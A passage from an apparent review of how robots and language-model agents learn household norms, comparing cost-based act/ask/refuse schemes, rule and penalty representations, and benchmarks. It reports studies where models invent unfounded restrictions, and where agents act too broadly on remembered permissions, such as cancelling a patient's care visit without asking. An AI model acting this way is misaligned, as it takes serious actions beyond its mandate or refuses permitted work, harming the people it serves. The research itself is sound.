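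The robot shouldn't treat every permission as a hint that other things are forbidden. If it refuses to fetch an umbrella and someone says, "You may take that one", the speaker is responding to the refusal, not listing everything the robot may touch. The robot could record whether a person volunteered a permission or was reacting to something, and draw the inference only from volunteered permissions.

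### The case against refusing

A robot that refused everything nobody had mentioned, to be safe, would be close to useless on its first day, and its owner would soon tire of giving it permissions. Broad permissions such as "anything in the kitchen" would help, but someone would have to think of them in advance, and new kinds of object keep arriving.

Gaus and Nichols make a similar argument about human societies. They think moral rules based on natural liberty have a large advantage in open, changing societies, because people can explore new situations without first getting permission. This is less convincing for a robot exploring other people's belongings, because its mistakes harm the owners, and some of those mistakes, like throwing out a photograph, are permanent.

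### From a threshold to a comparison of costs

The Yale robot's user can already make it more or less cautious by changing the obedience threshold, as in the example of the wallet that was 75% likely to be Alexis's. A sensible threshold depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

Let p be the chance that an action is forbidden, V the cost of a violation and R the cost of a needless refusal. Acting has an expected cost of pV, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Refusing is therefore cheaper when:

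p > R / (V + R)

If a violation is five times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold should be 1/6, or about 0.17. A threshold of 0.8, which would send the wallet to the bin, makes sense only if needlessly keeping an object is four times as bad as throwing out somebody's wallet. Any threshold above 0.5 makes sense only if a needless refusal is the worse mistake. That might be reasonable for moving a pencil, but hardly for throwing things away, so the robot should have different thresholds for different actions.

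The threshold cannot help with the parcel, because it deals only with doubt about whether a known rule applies. No rule covers the parcel, so the system gives a ban on moving it a value of 0, and the robot will move it whatever the threshold is. To be cautious about unmentioned cases, the robot also needs to estimate the chance that there is a rule it hasn't learned. It could base this estimate on the rules it has already learned in the household.

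With such an estimate, the robot can compare acting, refusing and asking. Suppose that asking carries a penalty of 1, because it interrupts somebody, and that the answer is always right.

| Chance that the action is forbidden | Act | Refuse | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (parcel, after a careful list) | 0.16 | 1.97 | 1 | act |
| 14% (parcel, after a quick tour) | 1.43 | 1.71 | 1 | ask |
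| 25% (parcel, after unrelated corrections) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | ask |
| 75% (the wallet) | 7.5 | 0.5 | 1 | refuse |

With these penalties, the robot should act when the chance is below 10%, refuse when it is above 50%, and ask in between. If nobody is home to answer, it should go back to the threshold of 0.17, so it would move the parcel in the second row and leave it in the third.

If the penalty for asking a question rises above about 1.67, asking never has the lowest expected penalty, whatever the chance of a ban. The tenth question of the morning probably annoys people more than the first, so a robot should save its questions for cases where a mistake would be serious. But this comparison undervalues questions whose answers apply to later cases. If someone says that the robot may move any parcel left on the stairs, it won't have to ask about the next one.

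The answer can also be wrong. Blake may cheerfully approve throwing out a photograph that Casey cherishes, so it matters whom the robot asks.

### Pepper's three questions

An early robot that learned norms by asking did not weigh these drawbacks. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) drove a Pepper robot through ten places on a university campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each place, Pepper guessed the type of room from video, and the experimenter typed in the correct answer. Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do there. Each question was about an action picked at random from a list of six: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. Ayub and Wagner set the limit of three arbitrarily, to avoid annoying people. Three questions took about ten seconds.

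Pepper stored each answer as a range between 0 and 1. A yes became [1, 1] and a no became [0, 0], both meaning complete certainty. If a second answer disagreed with the first, the range widened. For example, the experimenter said talking quietly was not allowed in the first library but allowed in the second, so Pepper stored [0, 0.5].

The five types of room and six actions make 30 combinations. Pepper never asked about six of them, including whether it could walk in a library. Ayub and Wagner left having Pepper act on its norms to future work, so they didn't need a closure principle. But a robot already in a library can't put the question off, because it has to either walk or stay where it is.

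The results also show that Pepper was too sure of its answers. It learned something about 24 combinations, and six of those have a widened range, which means it asked about them at least twice. Since it could ask at most 30 questions, it must have asked about those six exactly twice and the other 18 once. Every combination it asked about twice produced conflicting answers. Yet it treated the 18 single answers as certain, although a yes in one kitchen is only decent evidence about the next. The experimenter based the answers on earlier studies of norms, so the conflicts may reflect real disagreement among people.

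Choosing questions at random also wastes some of them. If Pepper had compared the likely consequences of wrong guesses, it could have asked first about actions that were likely both to come up and to bother someone.

### CATWAY: act, ask or refuse

A much more recent system does choose by comparing costs. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, describes a program that decides whether a robot controlled by a language model should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. It considers four possibilities. The instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks something it needs) or unsafe (it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority). The robot's operator sets the cost of each response:

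| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2 because a person who insists might talk the robot into it.

CATWAY picks the response with the lowest expected penalty. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe, the expected penalty is 2 for carrying it out, 1.1 for asking and 3.6 for refusing, so the robot asks. When clear and unsafe are the only two possibilities, the robot carries out the instruction only if it is more than about 95% likely to be clear.

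This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that instructions given a 90% probability of being clear are clear about 90% of the time. CATWAY has the language model classify each instruction ten times, then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions converts these classifications and ratings into probabilities.

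The ten votes alone are not enough, because they are usually unanimous. Suppose all ten are for "clear". A program that uses only votes has to leave some probability for the other three possibilities, for example by adding a fraction of a vote to each of the four. If it adds 0.4, the chance of "clear" is 89.7% and acting is slightly better than asking. If it adds 0.5, the chance is 87.5% and asking is better. A small change in the fitted fraction can therefore make the robot question every instruction that gets ten votes for "clear". Two of the six model set-ups that Derner tested had this problem and never carried out a clear instruction, but the extra ratings prevented it.

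Derner tested CATWAY on three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. On 441 new household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28 per instruction. Asking the model directly whether to act, ask or refuse gave an average penalty of 0.83, or 0.57 when the model was also told the penalties for mistakes. CATWAY's penalty was significantly lower than those of three simpler methods using the same models in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 comparisons for two new kinds of robot and 10 of 18 on a set of smart-home instructions by other researchers. CATWAY needs 11 model responses for each decision, compared with one for the simpler methods.

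CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six set-ups, a total of 852 decisions. The plain question to the model led to only one unsafe action in the same decisions, so almost none of the difference in cost came from preventing dangerous acts. CATWAY was more hesitant with household instructions. It carried out 72% of the clear ones right away, compared with 92% for the plain question, and asked about 29% of all household instructions, compared with 23%.

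All of these tests used written descriptions, and no robot carried out any of the plans. A script supplied the replies to CATWAY's questions. If CATWAY asked about an unsafe instruction, the scripted person insisted on it. But CATWAY refused nearly all unsafe instructions without asking, so the tests measured its resistance to pressure in only three cases.

CATWAY does not solve the problem of the parcel either. It counts an instruction as unsafe only if the instruction breaks a written safety rule or comes from the wrong person. If no rule mentions photographs, it permits a clear order from an authorised person to throw one out, which is natural liberty again. A household robot would need another category, for actions that break a rule nobody has told it about. Calibrating the probability that an action belongs in that category would be hard, because a few corrections are far fewer than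 432 labelled examples. A manufacturer could perhaps calibrate it on other households first, though their unspoken rules may differ.

Once the robot is in the home, people's answers to its questions can show whether it is too cautious. Derner suggests tracking how often people confirm an instruction unchanged after the robot asks about it, since a rising rate could mean the robot asks too much. This is untested, but the same idea would suit unmentioned cases. If people keep telling the robot that it may move parcels, it can lower its estimate of the probability that moving the next one is forbidden, and eventually stop asking.

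## Logical rules, penalties and written sentences as forms of a learned norm

A robot that asks about the parcel still has to store the answer, and the form it uses affects what it can do with the answer later. The Yale system stores norms as logical rules, while other systems use penalties or ordinary sentences. A correction from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* makes it easy to compare them. A robot is carrying a full cup of coffee across a desk, and its owner calls out, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The robot could store any of these:

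```
rule:      forbid carryCoffeeOver if isLaptop
penalty:   lose 5 points per metre travelled over the laptop
sentence:  "Carry open drinks around electronics, not over them."
```

All three forms would normally make the robot go round the laptop. The robot's behaviour would differ between them when the detour is very long, or when somebody puts a tablet on the desk.

### A rule that the robot can cite

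If the owner asks why the coffee took so long, a robot with the rule can point to it. This is a large part of Scheutz and Little's case for explicit norms. They criticise the alternative, a learned reward function, which is a formula that scores situations or actions so the robot can pick the highest-scoring one. Suppose the household also wants its coffee hot, and the robot can't satisfy both norms. With explicit norms, it can say which two clash and which one it put first. A reward function has already merged both into a single score, so the robot can choose but can't explain why. This objection is weaker when the score is a sum of named parts, such as "distance from the laptop", because a person can then see what each part contributes.

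Scheutz and Little built a learner that learns norms from demonstrations, not corrections. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a situation, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats all of those actions as permitted. It treats anything it has never seen as forbidden, so its closure principle is residual prohibition.

They tested it in a simulated supermarket with 437 positions, where the first task was to reach the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions that mattered. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of practice, whereas an ordinary trial-and-error learner took about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. The rule learner also broke no norms. On a full shopping trip, a trial-and-error learner could break norms more than 50 times in one early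 attempt, for example by bumping into shelves.

The comparison favours the rule learner, which had 1,000 demonstrations while the competing method had none. The demonstrations of reaching the baskets also came from a trial-and-error learner that lost 50 points for each violation, so it had already learned acceptable behaviour largely from penalties. Many of the 278 "obligations" were probably just efficient steps towards the baskets, a possibility Scheutz and Little acknowledge.

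A second algorithm learned rules more like real norms by comparing whole shopping trips. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These rules could apply in another shop, unlike an obligation to step north from one particular tile. But the algorithm could find them only because it already had terms for baskets and payment. The coffee rule similarly depends on somebody having given the robot a predicate for laptops.

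### Following the letter of the rule

A robot could obey the rule about the laptop without serving its purpose, by holding the cup a centimetre from the keyboard. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), Arnold and Scheutz discuss this kind of failure. They use "spirit" to mean the unstated purposes and limits that help people apply a norm in new circumstances. Their example is a shopper who follows the rule at a checkout for 12 items or fewer but annoys everyone in the queue by bringing 12 giant cases of bottles.

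Arnold and Scheutz doubt that a robot could learn the spirit of a norm from data alone. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step in front of a truck. A robot that has seen people push each other only in other situations would have no reason to push the pedestrian to safety. They also ask how many human judgments it would take to teach a robot "wait for your turn", and whether 100 or even 1,000 would be enough. But they don't think that adding more conditions to a rule is sufficient either. They propose combining common-sense inference with learning from data, in four steps:

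1. Learn to recognise the kind of situation, such as carrying something that could spill near something it could ruin.
2. Learn explicit norms for that kind of situation.
3. Learn which norms to follow when they conflict.
4. Learn which of the remaining actions best achieves the goal.

In 2023 they considered only the fourth step solved. The article presents an argument but no experiments. Its doubts about data are less convincing now that language models can often supply the common sense needed for the first step. A current model can easily predict that the laptop's owner would also mind coffee on a phone. The third step is harder, because a household may never have told the robot whether hot coffee matters more than a slightly safer route.

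### Putting a price on the laptop

A penalty suits norms that are a matter of degree. The robot can keep further away from the laptop when the cup is full than when it is nearly empty, and it can weigh the risk against the length of the detour. Suppose, as an invented example, that each metre of travel adds 1 point to the penalty and each metre over the laptop adds another 5. A straight 1-metre route with 0.4 metres over the laptop gets 3 points, so a detour that avoids the laptop has a lower penalty if it is shorter than 3 metres.

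| State of the desk | Cost of going straight | Cost of the detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear, with a 1.6-metre detour | 3 | 1.6 | detour |
| full of boxes, with a 4-metre detour | 3 | 4 | straight over the laptop |

In the second row, the robot takes a risk that the owner never agreed to. A penalty above 7.5 points per metre would prevent this, but a long enough detour would outweigh that penalty too. The logical rule would make the robot take the detour however long it was. The rule is better for a laptop, but the penalty's trade-off seems more sensible for a washable tablecloth.

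Penalties can also be learned from several kinds of feedback. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, let a teacher either tell the robot what to do or score what it has just done. The robot's reward function has adjustable weights, w, which determine how much it values each feature of its surroundings. From these it calculates π(a | s; w), the probability that it will take action a in situation s. It then adjusts the weights as follows:

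- after an instruction to take action a, it increases log π(a | s; w);
- after a score f for action a, it increases f × log π(a | s; w).

The instruction "Go round the laptop" therefore makes the robot more likely to go round it, and a score of −2 for passing over the laptop makes the robot less likely to do that again. An instruction works like a score of +1, except that the robot doesn't have to try the action first. Instructions and scores change the same weights, which belong to features rather than single positions, so one lesson about a laptop can affect what the robot does near every laptop.

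Hsiung and colleagues tested this on a grid of 50 squares, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding squares of prohibited colours. The teachers, also simulated, chose at random between instructing and scoring. All the mixtures of instruction and scoring worked fairly well. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more scoring tended to help the robot reach the goal. The best compromise seemed to be 70% instruction and 30% scoring.

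That ratio does not come from observing how people teach. Hsiung and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Chi and Malle on that question, in which most people who trained an agent to behave appropriately in a medical setting used both kinds of feedback. These teachers adapted to the robot's performance and to their impressions of it. Real teachers may therefore do better than the simulated ones, because they can choose when an instruction would be more useful than a score.

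Scores can also mislead a robot that misinterprets them. One simulated teacher scored each action by its long-term value compared with the robot's current habits, but the robot treated the score as a rating of the action alone. Robots that gave the future a lot of weight reached the goal but broke many norms, while those that gave it little weight broke few norms but rarely reached the goal. An owner who says "better" when the cup passes over only the corner of the laptop could cause similar confusion.

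### Combining rules with penalties

A robot can attach a penalty to a logical rule, as SYMPLEX did when its car left the road to avoid a pothole. In earlier work that Scheutz and Little describe, Kasenberg and Scheutz gave each explicit norm a weight. When a robot can't satisfy every norm, it breaks the ones with the smallest total weight, so it can make trade-offs and still name the norms involved.

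Inverse reinforcement learning, which can help produce logical rules, is usually used to work backwards from people's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. For example, if people carrying coffee keep taking the long way round laptops, they must care about something besides speed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) combines this method with rule induction to produce a set of logical rules instead of an unexplained score.

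In tests on a traffic simulator and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one, the method found a compact set of rules that described the constraints. A trial-and-error learner that started with these rules trained faster and broke none of the norms during or after training. This shows that the two forms can work together, but the Tower of Hanoi has precise rules that everybody follows. A household robot might have to watch people carry coffee many times to learn a norm that its owner could explain in one sentence.

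In a workshop paper from the same year, Baert, Leroux and Simoens write that methods of this kind are easier to explain when they represent constraints as logical rules or lists of situations, while those that scale to complex problems are harder to interpret. A robot arm needs a method that scales to some extent, because it moves continuously and its movements don't always go as planned. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues later developed a method for such conditions in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

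*ILCL* (2025) instead uses a more expressive logic, whose formulas can describe the order of events. Such a logic could express "no coffee over the laptop until the lid is on", which the Yale rules cannot. *ILCL* searches for constraints by swapping parts between candidate formulas.

### From a conversation to numbered rules

A written sentence can mention electronics, lids or anything else, even if no designer has defined a predicate for it. The robot relies on a language model to interpret the sentence in each case. An early example is TidyBot (Wu et al., 2023), which gives a language model a few examples of where somebody keeps things and has it summarise them as general rules. If a mug and a glass go in the cupboard, the model might conclude that all drinking vessels do. TidyBot does not ask the person whether the summary is right.

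Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) describe a system that does ask questions, CLIPR, in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*. Applied to the coffee, it would work like this:

1. The language model reads some sample requests, such as "bring my coffee to the desk", with several possible actions for each. It does not see which action the person prefers.
2. It looks for differences between the actions that the conversation hasn't settled, such as whether the cup passes over a phone.
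3. It asks about one of them, and repeats this until it judges that it knows enough or runs out of questions.
4. It writes the answers up as a numbered list of rules, which guides its later choices.
5. If its accuracy drops unusually far below its past average, it considers asking another question and rewriting the rules.
6. It accepts a new version only if that version does at least as well on recent decisions.

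Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with other methods on three sets of written household tasks. They averaged the results over four language models and used another language model to simulate the user.

| Information about the user | Kitchen requests | Putting things away | Fetching preferred items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR's rules | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| TidyBot's rules | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
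| a conversation, without written rules | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| examples with the right answers | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| none | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

The third set of tasks depended on how the user ranked items in ten categories, such as sodas. TidyBot did no better there than a model with no information about the user, presumably because 11 examples revealed too little of each ranking. CLIPR did better than TidyBot and could ask the user about the rest of each ranking. It also did better than a method that kept the whole conversation but wrote no rules. That method asked different questions and could not revise what it had learned, so written rules alone do not explain the gap. CLIPR was still wrong in more than half of the cases that involved putting things away.

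In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of situations similar to its examples, compared with 69.5% for the unsummarised conversation. In less familiar situations, the figures were 87.3% and 85.3%, too close to show a real difference. Written rules may therefore have helped less in less familiar situations.

All but one of the participants agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. But in the published example, someone says to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR writes "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch". A person can catch a slip like this only by reading the list carefully.

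When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR's check on new versions of its rules rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes. The other eight passed because they did not lower accuracy on the decisions it checked. The check covers only decisions made since the last update, so a rewrite could undo an older lesson about the laptop if no recent decision involved coffee near it. CLIPR also assumes that people's preferences stay the same, and revises its rules only to correct misunderstandings.

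### Changing what the robot pays attention to

FLEX, Lee and colleagues' system for the coffee robot, turns a sentence into something like a penalty. A language model adds, broadens or removes features in a list, such as the cup's distance from the laptop. It adds a feature only if the existing ones don't cover the correction, and writes a short program to measure the new feature. The robot scores a route by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results.

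FLEX needs demonstrations as well as a correction, because it learns the weights from demonstrations. It uses corrections to learn which features matter, not how much they matter, so it would also miss the "even further" in a remark like "Stay even further away from the laptop".

The language model helps to resolve ties like the one in the Yale system. In one simulated scene, the laptop and the phone are both metal and electronic. If people had forbidden the robot to carry coffee over either of them, "metal" and "electronic" would fit equally well for a rule learner. A language model can choose "electronic" by drawing on general knowledge that coffee damages circuit boards. FLEX's vocabulary is more flexible than the Yale system's, but it may generalise only with properties from the scene's description, so somebody or something still has to label the phone as electronic.

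Lee and colleagues tested FLEX on seven kinds of mistaken feature list in a simple simulated world, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). Its average score for each kind was between 0.91 and 1.00. When the same language model rewrote the whole list in a single step, the averages ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, so splitting the job into steps made it more reliable. In separate trials, adding a feature failed 8.6% of the time, broadening one 5.7% and removing one 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one. Many may do little harm, but a household that gives dozens of corrections would probably encounter some serious ones.

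### Personal rules inside fixed limits

*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) keeps personal rules separate from the safety constraints that programmers write, so a robot that misreads a sentence about coffee should still not hit anyone with its arm. The planner considers only actions that satisfy the safety constraints. There are usually many, such as different routes across the desk, and the robot picks one that also satisfies what it has learned about the person.

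Some of this personal knowledge is a number, such as how much the robot's arm may block somebody's view, and the rest is text. In one meal-assistance system, a language model summarises which dipping sauces a person has asked for, then judges whether the person would like a particular sauce with the next bite. A coffee robot could similarly store a summary such as "doesn't want drinks carried over electronics" and use a language model to judge whether the person would accept each safe route.

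In an online study, 60 people considered five meals with a feeding robot and gave feedback after each choice. From the second meal on, they significantly preferred the choices of the robot that learned over those of one that didn't. This is a weak test, because the second robot had no information about them. One participant then had the fifth meal with a real robot. When a drink appeared that was absent from earlier meals, the robot moved both the plate and the drink to keep the person's view clear. It could do this because it had learned a constraint about the view instead of a fixed position for the plate.

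The planner can also speed up learning by choosing the safe options it is least sure are acceptable. In a simulation about fetching books, the robot offered *The Double Helix* and learned that the user disliked nonfiction. This is harmless with books, but the same strategy could lead a robot to carry coffee over a tablet to find out whether anyone objects. Silver and colleagues' safety constraints would prevent this only if a programmer had anticipated it, so the robot should ask instead.

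Programmers also must decide in advance which kinds of personal constraints the robot can learn. A robot with a template for sauces but none for routes could not store the remark about the laptop, even though its language model could interpret it.

### When a tablet appears on the desk

Suppose the owner now buys a tablet and wants to know whether the robot will carry coffee over it.

| Form | Inspecting it | Revising it | Applying it to the tablet |
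|---|---|---|---|
| logical rule | read its conditions | add or remove a condition | works if a predicate in the rule covers tablets |
| penalty | read its named features, or test sample routes | give scores or more demonstrations | works if the tablet has the penalised feature |
| sentence | read it | rewrite it | a language model decides whether it covers the tablet |

The sentence is the easiest to read, but the owner can't be sure from it what the robot will do. "Carry open drinks around electronics" probably covers the tablet, but the owner can't tell whether the language model will also count a desk lamp as electronics, or a travel mug with a loose lid as an open drink. The logical rule is less natural to read but gives a definite answer, which is currently that the robot may carry coffee over the tablet.

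When a penalty's features are named, people can also spot a missing feature that doesn't show in the robot's behaviour. In one of Lee and colleagues' test sequences, a phone lies so close to the laptop that a robot avoiding the laptop also avoids the phone. The user is satisfied until somebody takes the laptop away. Anyone who had looked at the robot's features would have noticed that none covered the phone.

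Rules are also the easiest to revise precisely, because a program can list every known object whose treatment would change. Changing a penalty can affect every route where the robot weighs that penalty against something else. Rewriting a sentence takes the least skill, but the household would have to test the new wording to find out what else changed.

A robot could get some of the benefits of each form by combining rules, penalties and sentences. It could keep the owner's sentence, have a language model list the objects on the desk that the sentence seems to cover, and show the list to the owner. If the list were "laptop, phone, tablet, lamp", the owner could cross out the lamp. The robot could then store the approved list as a rule, use a penalty to decide how far to stay from each object, and go back to the sentence when a new object appeared.

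## Whether language models keep a learned norm within its scope

A robot that stores "Carry open drinks around electronics" as a sentence leaves a language model to decide what the sentence covers. How well that works depends on three abilities that are easy to confuse:

- knowing a common norm, such as leaving other people's belongings alone, without anyone mentioning it;
- following a norm that somebody states, even an unusual one such as "children eat before their grandparents here";
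- inferring an unfamiliar norm from a few reactions, and then applying it only where it belongs.

A model that is excellent at following rules can still be poor at inferring them. Most of the tests below date from 2026, and none used a physical robot.

### Knowing a norm without acting on it

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) has 550 simulated scenes in which a robot can reach an everyday goal in an acceptable or an unacceptable way. For example, it can cross a road at the crosswalk or cut straight over. The instruction includes only the goal, and pictures from the robot's viewpoint show what makes the norm relevant. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned the robot's actions in every scene under three conditions.

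| Hint | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| a broad category, such as "traffic rules" | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| the rule itself | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without a hint, 779 of the 1,650 runs reached the goal while breaking the norm. That is about 70% of runs that reached the goal.

The models did worst on returning shared objects and washing used dishes. They reached the stated goal in more than 60% of these runs but never followed the norm. Both tasks involve extra work that nobody requested, so the models may have failed partly because they treat an instruction as a full list of what to do, rather than because they don't know that people wash the dishes they use.

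A comparison using only Gemini 3 Pro supports this reading. When a program looked up five general norms in a large database and added them to the instruction, compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. When the researchers instead described the relevant people and objects in words, without stating any rule, compliance rose to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% reached when they stated the rule. Gemini 3 Pro apparently knew most of the norms already but didn't connect them with what was in the picture. However, the descriptions were also hints, because a person had chosen which details to include. Reminding a household robot that the mug on the desk is Casey's might be more useful than giving it another rule about property.

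The scenes were short and synthetic, and the robot acted through high-level commands. A physical robot using the same models would probably do no better, because it would also have to deal with poor views and clumsy movements. Newer models may improve on these results.

People also rely on norms to understand requests. Someone laying the table who asks for "the mug" presumably wants a clean one, while someone washing up wants a dirty one. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) built a written test of this in *Where Norms and References Collide*. They started with 120 short scenes, each containing an ambiguous request, and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object the researchers intended won or tied for the most votes, and used a program to produce 9,000 variations.

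GPT-4.1 did best of the 12 models, choosing the intended object in 59.6% of cases. When the researchers listed the relevant norms, its score rose to 99.6%. The average across all models rose from 44.1% to 70.5%.

The lower scores are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because even in the 51 selected scenes, people chose only the intended object in just half of their answers. GPT-4.1's score of 99.6% shows that it could apply the designers' list, but not that it understood speakers better than people do. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the text stated which mugs were dirty, whereas a robot would have to see this.

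### Following a stated norm

A model that serves the grandparents first when told to may only be doing what it would have done anyway. Kim and colleagues checked for this in LUDIUS by reversing the stated rules in 11 episodes about a Korean family celebrating the Lunar New Year, so that a rule to serve elders before children, for example, became a rule to serve children first. Seven frontier models each controlled the simulated robot in all 11 episodes, for 77 combinations of model and episode. The models passed 57 of these under the original rules, and passed 56 of those 57 again under the reversed rules.

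This is strong evidence that the models were acting on the rule they were given and not on custom, but it covers only the cases that a model had already passed. Of all 100 episodes about this family's norms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 each passed 87%, GPT-6 Astra passed 85%, and the much older GPT-4o passed 37%. Some failures were practical. Fable 5.2, for example, attempted a suitable response in 91% of the episodes but passed only 87%.

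The benchmark also partly tests scope. In one example, the robot asks whether it may clear away a cup, and the resident replies that the table will have a bit more room now. This indirectly permits the robot to clear that cup but nothing else. In other episodes, the robot fails if it treats something it has seen once as a habit. The best models from each provider averaged about 88% on the skill that includes indirect permission and 87% on the one that includes habits. Both skills also cover much else, so the scores don't isolate scope.

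The simulator gives the robot the household's rules in writing and identifies the speaker. A physical robot would have to hear the rule correctly and recognise the speaker itself. If it did, the reversal result should carry over fairly well, because that result depends mostly on how a model handles a written rule.

Stating a rule is not always enough, as the 63.8% in NormAct shows. A robot told to stay out of private rooms, for example, must still find another way to deliver the laundry. As the hints in NormAct became more specific, the models more often followed the norm but failed the goal, or achieved the goal by breaking the norm. Such failures rose from 6.8% of runs without a hint to 21.9% of runs where the hint stated the rule.

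### Inferring a norm that nobody could guess

If a robot leaves Casey's plate alone after a remark about Casey's mug, it may have learned from the remark, or it may just have applied the ordinary manners in its training text. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues gave their simulated communities 50 arbitrary norms that a model could not predict from general knowledge. In one community, everyone must leave by the left door. In others, people may move only on even-numbered turns, or must queue in a zigzag. A model may have read about one-way doors, but it could not predict from that text which door this café uses. Real communities also have arbitrary rules, such as how far to stand from a stranger.

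The test, NormGym, works like this:

1. A newcomer controlled by a language model enters a café, drawn as a grid, with errands of its own, such as ordering and then leaving.
2. For 200 steps it sees everybody's moves. A red cross briefly marks anyone who breaks the norm. At least one other character doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can learn from someone else's mistakes.
3. At each step it writes down its best guess at the norm.
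4. The researchers freeze the final guess and test the newcomer in the same café with new starting positions and errands, and then in another place, such as a bank or a library.

In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it finishes both errands without a violation.

| Newcomer | New situations in the café | A different place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
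| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the norm stated | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| best human result for each norm | 88% | 88% |

Four smaller models succeeded at most 4% of the time. The human figures cover 25 of the norms. About four people attempted each one and only the best result counted, so the figures show that people can solve the tasks but don't measure how well a typical person would do.

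GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when the researchers told it the norm, so it had more difficulty inferring the norm than obeying it. The two strongest models scored only three or four percentage points lower in a new place, so much of what they had learned did not depend on the café's layout.

The models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after somebody else's, and hardly at all after watching people comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once decided that it must not come within six squares of anyone from another social group. It then watched other characters make 173 such moves without penalty, and gave up the idea only when it was penalized for a move of its own. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both observation and their own experience. A household robot that learned as the models did might see someone scold Blake for taking Casey's mug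 and still need to be corrected itself before it learned the norm.

The models also learned norms that didn't exist, as Oldenburg and Tan's simulated newcomer did. Li and colleagues split each model's final guess into separate rules. For Opus 5, 43% of these were unfounded additions, and another 29% repeated its instructions. In one case it correctly learned how to queue but also inferred that everyone had to avoid certain areas. Such a rule lowers a model's success rate only if it leads to a violation or prevents the newcomer from finishing, so a robot could score well while needlessly staying out of the pantry.

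The researchers trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training method raised its success rate only from 0% to 13.7%, and the model still learned almost nothing from other characters' behaviour.

Learning from corrections is easier in NormGym than in a home in one respect, because the red cross appears at once and is always right, while a robot in a kitchen would have to interpret a frown or silence. But a person can also give a reason, as in "Don't, that's Casey's!", and the red cross always comes without one. The percentages therefore can't be used to predict how well a robot would learn from spoken corrections. The models' tendency to add rules seems more likely to carry over, since a home has even more coincidences that could be mistaken for norms.

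### Broad notes and broad readings

A robot may understand a remark correctly but misuse it later. Many programs built on language models keep notes between sessions, and *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a harmless conversation can lead to a bad action later. For example, Casey might let a robot take an umbrella from the hall, and the robot might later take Casey's laptop.

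| What the robot wrote down | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| "Casey doesn't mind if I take things." | The note is too broad: write-time overgeneralisation. |
| "Casey let me take the black umbrella on Monday." | The note is sound, but the robot applied it too widely: read-time overgeneralisation. |

Let S(H) be the situations in which the original conversation justifies an action, and S(m) the situations that the stored memory covers. Write-time overgeneralisation means that S(m) includes situations outside S(H). Read-time overgeneralisation means that the agent acts on the memory in a situation outside both S(H) and S(m). A word-for-word transcript covers exactly what people said, so any unjustified action it leads to must result from a read-time error.

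Liang and colleagues used this fact to separate the two errors. They gave text-based agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent then wrote a note. In a new session, the agent received its note, the transcript or no memory, and was given a simulated task in which a mistake would be serious. In one task, a user wants to cancel a care visit because the patient's son will be there, but the visit includes eye drops that the son isn't trained to give. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten runs without memory, but cancelled the visit in all ten runs with its note.

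The table shows how often agents took such an action without asking, across 100 everyday scenarios.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
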